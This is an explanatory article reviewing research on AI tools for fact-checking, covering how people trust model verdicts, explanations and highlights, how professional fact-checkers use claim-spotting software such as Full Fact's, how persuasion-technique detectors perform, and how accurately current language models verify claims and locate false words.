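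Overall, people trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally. Penn State, where the team worked, reports in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that people tended to trust AI to spot telltale language and humans to piece together evidence from several sources. People assumed machines were objective and precise but lacked human judgement, and these two beliefs cancelled each other out.

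Readers understood the evidence-based flags better than the ones about wording, but they were also more likely to make readers think that an algorithm lacks the judgement the job requires. This is a problem for designers, because readers are most comfortable with software that looks for suspicious wording, and wording is a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether readers were right to divide the work this way. A tool that only supplies quotations might avoid some of the distrust, since readers would weigh the evidence themselves. Liao and colleagues did not test such a tool, because all their posts carried a verdict.

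### When an explanation is worth having

The best argument for explanations is speed. At the rates that Si and colleagues measured, a person could check about 59 claims an hour with explanations and get 44 right, or check about 24 with passages and get 17 right. Explanations are clearly better for someone who needs a rough sorting of many claims, although they would also lead to 15 mistakes an hour instead of 6.

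Explanations can also help lay readers who would struggle with the passages. The search program in that experiment found every sentence needed to check a claim only 81.5% of the time, and people could misread what it found. One participant was shown passages and a correct explanation for the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant saw only a couple of tours mentioned in the passages but still judged the claim true. An explanation can point out which sentence matters and why. Warren and colleagues' participants valued explanations as summaries of the evidence.

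Whether explanations also improve accuracy depends on how often the model is right. The calculation used for the DeepMind results also works for the other two experiments. The fourth column of the table gives the model accuracy above which people would be more accurate with an explanation than with passages. The last column gives the model accuracy above which they would be more accurate still if they accepted every verdict from the model. Both columns assume that a change in the model's accuracy would not change how often people are correct when the model is right or when it is wrong.

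| Experiment | Accuracy with passages (model right / wrong) | Accuracy with explanation (model right / wrong) | Explanation beats passages above | Accepting everything beats explanation above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 79% / 64% | 86% / 45% | 74% | 76% |
| Si and colleagues | 79% / 54% | 87% / 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Irons and colleagues | 84% / 81% | 98% / 41% | 74% | 95% |

Although the three experiments used different models and tasks, passages stop being the more accurate choice at about the same point in each, when the model is right 70% to 74% of the time. Current models exceed that on many kinds of claims. But in two of the three experiments, explanations are the best option only within a range of two or three percentage points of model accuracy. Above that range, readers would get the most answers right by accepting the model's answer without reading the explanation.

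The exception is the experiment by Irons and colleagues. People who saw explanations could not open the article, but they accepted nearly every right answer, so the effort was worthwhile even though they caught only two in five wrong answers. Their task was to judge whether an answer matched a particular article, and explanations may be more useful for that than for deciding whether a claim is true.

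An editor may want a person involved more to catch the model's few errors than to raise overall accuracy. In all three experiments, people missed more of those errors when they saw a verdict instead of passages. Marked facts caused a similar problem for students checking an AI system's answers, who worked faster but were less likely to notice mistakes.

Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when the model is probably right and passages when it is probably wrong. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this with their experienced workers, using the assistant's confidence to choose the kind of help. It did no better than giving everyone the same kind of help, probably because, on the sentences where the assistant was confident, it was more accurate alone than people were with any kind of help.

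## Highlights in the work of professional fact-checkers

In the experiments so far, researchers gave most participants the claims, and often the evidence as well. Professional fact-checkers have to find claims worth checking, gather the evidence themselves and publish their reasons. The same highlight could therefore help or harm them more than it would a crowd worker.

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about what they need from software. The participants, interviewed in mid-2024, had between 2 and 12 years of experience. The sample is small, although the last two interviews raised no new themes. The researchers also relied on what participants said about their work and did not watch them do it.

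### A claim's path through a fact-checking desk

Suppose a mayor says on a two-hour podcast that violent crime in the city has doubled since 2020. A fact-checker first has to find the claim, and software can help by transcribing the podcast and highlighting sentences that contain checkable claims. The fact-checker loses only a few seconds on a wrong highlight but may never check a claim the software missed. The interviewees liked these tools and mostly didn't mind not knowing how they worked. A Nigerian journalist had noticed that one tool tended to flag figures and superlatives such as "highest". If that is right, the tool might miss a claim like "the new shelter has made the streets unsafe".

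The desk then chooses which claims to pursue. At the Nigerian journalist's organisation, reporters propose claims, and staff discuss at a weekly meeting which ones are spreading and can be checked. A highlight could separate the checkable part of the mayor's sentence from the opinion around it. But the words alone don't show how many people have heard the claim or whether anyone has time to investigate it.

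The interviewees described gathering evidence as the core of the job. They prefer primary sources, so they would look for police statistics rather than a news story about them. In a long police report, a highlight could point to the relevant table. Interviewees wanted software to mark the relevant part of a document and explain the choice, though they would still check the source. A highlight can't show that the software overlooked a better source, or that the necessary figures were never published. In such cases, fact-checkers often call an expert.

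Fact-checkers then decide on a verdict. Perhaps recorded offences did double, but only because the police began counting more kinds of offence. Highlights could distinguish the part of the claim that the figures support from the part they don't, which a single "true" or "false" can't do. Mistakes at this step are serious, so fact-checkers review each other's work. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article is published.

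Finally, the published article has to let readers retrace the check, and fact-checkers can include a marked table or video frame there. One Polish fact-checker wanted detection tools to supply timestamps and screenshots of suspected manipulation, partly so readers could see the flaw for themselves.

### Why confidence scores and marked words fall short

Tools that detect AI-generated images and video often give a percentage, such as a 99.9% likelihood that an image is AI-generated. Several interviewees didn't know how to interpret these numbers. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a score of 70% with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for example that a key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted.

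These fact-checkers wanted to know how good the evidence was, but a confidence score describes how certain the model is of its answer. A model could give a high confidence score to a verdict that depends on one bad source.

Scores still influenced some fact-checkers. One in India described being about 50% sure that something was AI-generated and becoming more confident when a tool also classified it that way. This could be a sensible use of a second opinion or automation bias, depending on how often the tool is right. Several interviewees ran the same item through more than one tool, which guards against errors only if the tools make different mistakes.

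Highlights alone aren't enough for fact-checkers, because they have to explain the whole process behind a verdict. They wanted to know what the software had searched for, which sources it had checked, why it had selected some of them and how these led to the verdict. Highlighting text in a source covers only one of these steps, and highlighting the words in a claim that influenced a classifier doesn't cover any of them.

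The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation must describe what the software actually did. The Polish fact-checker who wanted screenshots would accept a simplified account that pointed readers to useful clues. An American journalist worried that a tool might make up its explanation of how it worked. A simplified account is easier to defend when readers can check the clue for themselves, as they can with a mouth that moves out of time with the speech but not with a word's weight in a classifier.

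### Finding claims with Full Fact's software

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, makes one of the best-known tools for spotting claims. According to the charity's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the software monitors newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media and parliamentary records, and processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday.

A version of BERT sorts the sentences by type of claim, such as quantity or cause and effect. It removes predictions, because nobody can verify them yet. According to Full Fact, this step reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Other models identify the topic and the speaker, and each claim gets a score for "checkworthiness", an estimate of whether it deserves a fact-checker's time. Every morning, fact-checkers see the highest-scoring claims under topic headings. A separate tool looks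 for repeats of claims they have already checked.

For long videos, a generative model picks out passages in the transcript that make specific health claims, give advice or use emotive language. In a two-hour podcast, it found a section containing vaccine misinformation, which saved the fact-checkers a lot of time. They watch the passages the model picks out themselves before deciding whether to investigate.

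Full Fact never uses the software to judge whether a claim is true, because it believes no model can do this reliably. Fact-checkers therefore can't be misled by a wrong verdict from the software, but they can still miss a false claim that it ranks too low, and they have no easy way to notice when this happens. Full Fact's descriptions of the tool don't include its precision or recall.

The best evidence of a benefit is a survey in Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026). More than 25 Arab fact-checking organisations used the tools in a pilot, and 15 completed surveys before and after. Thirteen said the tools significantly sped up their work, and 13 said they could monitor more media outlets. Twelve said they could check speeches live, including seven that could not do so before.

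The survey had no comparison group, and the organisations that didn't respond may have found the tools less useful. One before-and-after comparison may also involve two different tasks. Before the pilot, only one organisation said media monitoring took less than an hour a day, while afterwards eight said they could extract claims in under an hour. The move to live checking is more convincing because it is a specific change in what the organisations could do. None of these results shows whether the organisations chose better claims or reached more accurate verdicts.

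The tools have also lost users. In early 2025, Full Fact reported that over 40 organisations in 30 countries used them, but its *Annual Review 2025* gives 29 organisations in 14 countries. The Arab organisations lost access after Google cut its funding in 2025, which may explain part of the drop.

### Looking beyond the highlighted claims

A claim-spotting tool does less harm if people keep looking for claims it missed. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, observed people doing this. Their 22 participants, mostly young and experienced with data, checked an article about films against a dataset. They could have AI highlight claims, mark claims themselves or do both. Of the 161 highlighted claims, AI found 88 and participants added 73.

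Fifteen of the 22 participants started with the AI's highlights, but few treated them as complete. Two investigated only claims that the AI had found. Each checked four claims, judged all four to be correct and reported the highest possible confidence. The researchers had planted six claims in the article, only three of them correct. The two participants may have checked sentences other than the planted claims, so this doesn't prove that they made mistakes, but automation bias would produce this pattern.

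The participants were not professionals, and the researchers had told them to look for claims. The study also had no group without AI highlights, so it can't show whether the highlights made people overlook anything.

### A browser tool that marks persuasion techniques

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the Verification Assistant, a tool for journalists within a browser extension that has over 140,000 users. A journalist enters the address of an article or post, and the assistant extracts the text, searches databases of earlier fact-checks for matching claims and reports any known problems with the website. It also highlights sentences that appear to use any of 23 persuasion techniques. Hovering over a highlighted sentence shows the name of the technique, and a slider sets how confident the detector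 must be before it highlights a sentence.

The detector scored a macro-F1 of 23.7 out of 100 and a micro-F1 of 41.8 on average across nine languages, three of which were not in its training data. Both figures combine results for all the techniques, but in different ways. The F1 formula can also be written in terms of correct marks, false marks and misses:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed)

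Macro-F1 is the plain average of the techniques' F1 scores, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 adds up the marks and misses for all the techniques and applies the formula once, so common techniques affect it most. Here is an invented example with two techniques, loaded language and whataboutism (answering a criticism with a counter-accusation).

| | Correct marks | False marks | Missed | F1 |
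|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% |
| Whataboutism | 1 | 4 | 9 | 13% |
| Counts added together | 61 | 44 | 49 | 57% |

The micro-F1 is 57%, but the macro-F1, the average of 60% and 13%, is only 37%. The assistant's macro-F1 is also well below its micro-F1, which suggests that its detector works much better on common techniques than on rare ones.

Suppose an article contains 24 uses of persuasion techniques. The next table shows three invented slider settings, each with an F1 close to the detector's micro-F1.

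| Slider setting | Marks shown | Correct | False | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 41% |
| Medium | 24 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 42% |
| Loose | 48 | 15 | 33 | 9 | 42% |

With the slider on the strict setting, most marks are right, but the tool marks fewer than a third of the techniques. On the loose setting, it marks most of them, along with more than twice as many false marks. A journalist can read a falsely marked sentence and disagree, but nothing on the screen shows which techniques the tool missed.

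The assistant also lets users display one technique at a time. If a technique has an F1 of about 24% and equal numbers of false marks and misses, roughly three in four of its marks would be wrong. But when the assistant marks a persuasive sentence and names the wrong technique, the error counts as both a false mark and a miss. A journalist who ignores the names may therefore find the highlights somewhat more accurate than the scores indicate.

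Highlights in other parts of the assistant mean something different. The topic and genre tabs highlight the sentences with the highest attention scores, which supposedly influenced the classifier most. Their slider sets a threshold for importance, while the slider for persuasion techniques sets one for confidence. A journalist could easily take both kinds of highlight as warnings about the sentence. After feedback from users, the developers added pop-ups that explain what each classifier measures.

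### Approval and accuracy

Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at an international fact-checking conference, and overall satisfaction with the assistant averaged 3.56 out of 5. About 61% of respondents used it often or very often, so they were probably keener on it than the average user. The assistant received 18,106 requests in 2025, so at most about 13% of the extension's 140,000 users tried it that year. It failed to extract the content in 30.8% of user requests. In test sessions, the team asked journalists how the outputs affected their judgement, but the paper doesn't report whether they became more accurate.

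A larger survey shows how far approval and accuracy can differ. For the 2025 conference paper *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, Altoe, Pinto and Pinto recruited 103 journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The journalists evaluated a system that turns a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, searches the web for answers, chooses one of up to six verdicts and writes an article explaining it. The explanations were text without highlights.

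The journalists read a description and an example, then rated questions, summaries and verdicts for five claims. They did not use the system to check anything. Of the journalists, 93% found the process at least adequately trustworthy, although a third of that group chose only "adequate". In 81.2% of the evaluations, journalists considered the system's summary at least as credible and rigorous as a human fact-checker's.

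Yet journalists judged that the system's summary agreed factually with the human one in only 67% of evaluations. If both percentages cover the same evaluations, then in at least one in seven, a journalist rated the system's summary as no less credible than the human one despite judging that the facts didn't match. Some journalists may have thought the human fact-checker was wrong, but they may also have been responding to fluent writing.

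Altoe and colleagues measured the system's accuracy separately, by comparing its verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. It scored 80% on political claims, but this "soft accuracy" counts a verdict as correct if it is within one step of the human verdict, such as "true" when the fact-checker chose "mostly true". With the mix of verdicts in the system's training data, a program that always answered "half true" would score 61%. The system's other scores show that it did much more than this, but 80% is less impressive than it sounds. On claims from three fact-checking organisations, the final version scored 70%, even after the researchers removed unverifiable claims and claims about images.

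In an earlier evaluation that Warren and colleagues describe, professional journalists found that a different tool classified only 59% of claims correctly and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether highlights make working fact-checkers more accurate. Warren and colleagues note that researchers have tested explanations for fact-checking almost entirely on lay people. The closest study tested the news dashboard on 27 journalists, who were not necessarily specialist fact-checkers.

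Results from lay readers may not apply to professional fact-checkers. Colleagues who review an article could catch a wrong verdict that a highlight had encouraged. They are less likely to notice a claim that nobody chose to check because the software didn't highlight it, since they would have no article about it to review.

### How well current models verify claims

Most of the experiments used models far weaker than today's. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that combines several language models to check scientific claims. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added, it was 96.2% accurate on the development set, and it came first or joint first in all four categories of the official test. The system also used the fact that the claims came in pairs, a clue that a newsroom wouldn't have.

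Claims that require several steps of reasoning have been harder. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) tested models from 2025 on such claims, and the best listed result was 66.5%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the tasks differ, the gap between this and SciTrue's score doesn't measure how much models have improved.

*VeriTaS* (2026) tested newer models on claims that can involve images and video. Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest errors, both with and without web search. Almost every model did worst on video claims, and many were strongly biased towards rating claims as "compromised".

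Public chatbots have made similar mistakes with video and images. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly dated a police video of a rally to 2020. Grok and Google's AI overviews also said that fake images showed a real train attack.

### How well current models locate false words

A useful highlight must mark the right words, which is harder than judging a whole claim. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, tested this at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei. They changed names, numbers, dates and other details in real articles, then asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words without searching the web. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were actual errors (precision), and it found 38.8% of all the wrong words (recall), for an F1 of 52.0%.

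The model did much worse on 147 real errors that Nikkei had corrected after publication, with an F1 of 16.9%. These errors had already escaped the newspaper's checks, so they were probably harder than average to find. In the first test, the model did best on errors that contradicted the surrounding text and much worse on those that required outside knowledge, so web search might help considerably.

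But language models struggle to find the false parts of a story even when they are given the true version. *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 280 fake news stories, each with the true story it distorted, and asked them to mark the false parts. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an F1 of about 30% for exact matches with the human annotators' marks and 43% when any overlap counted as a match. The task is partly a matter of judgement, but two annotators agreed with each other far more closely, at about 70% for exact matches and 85% for overlaps.

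Most passages that the best models marked contained false information, so the bigger problem was the false information they missed. In one story, the models did not mark the change from "hoax" to "controversy" in a description of the Pizzagate conspiracy theory. Newer models may do better. With results like these, an editor could use the marks as prompts to check particular words, but would still have to read the unmarked text just as carefully.
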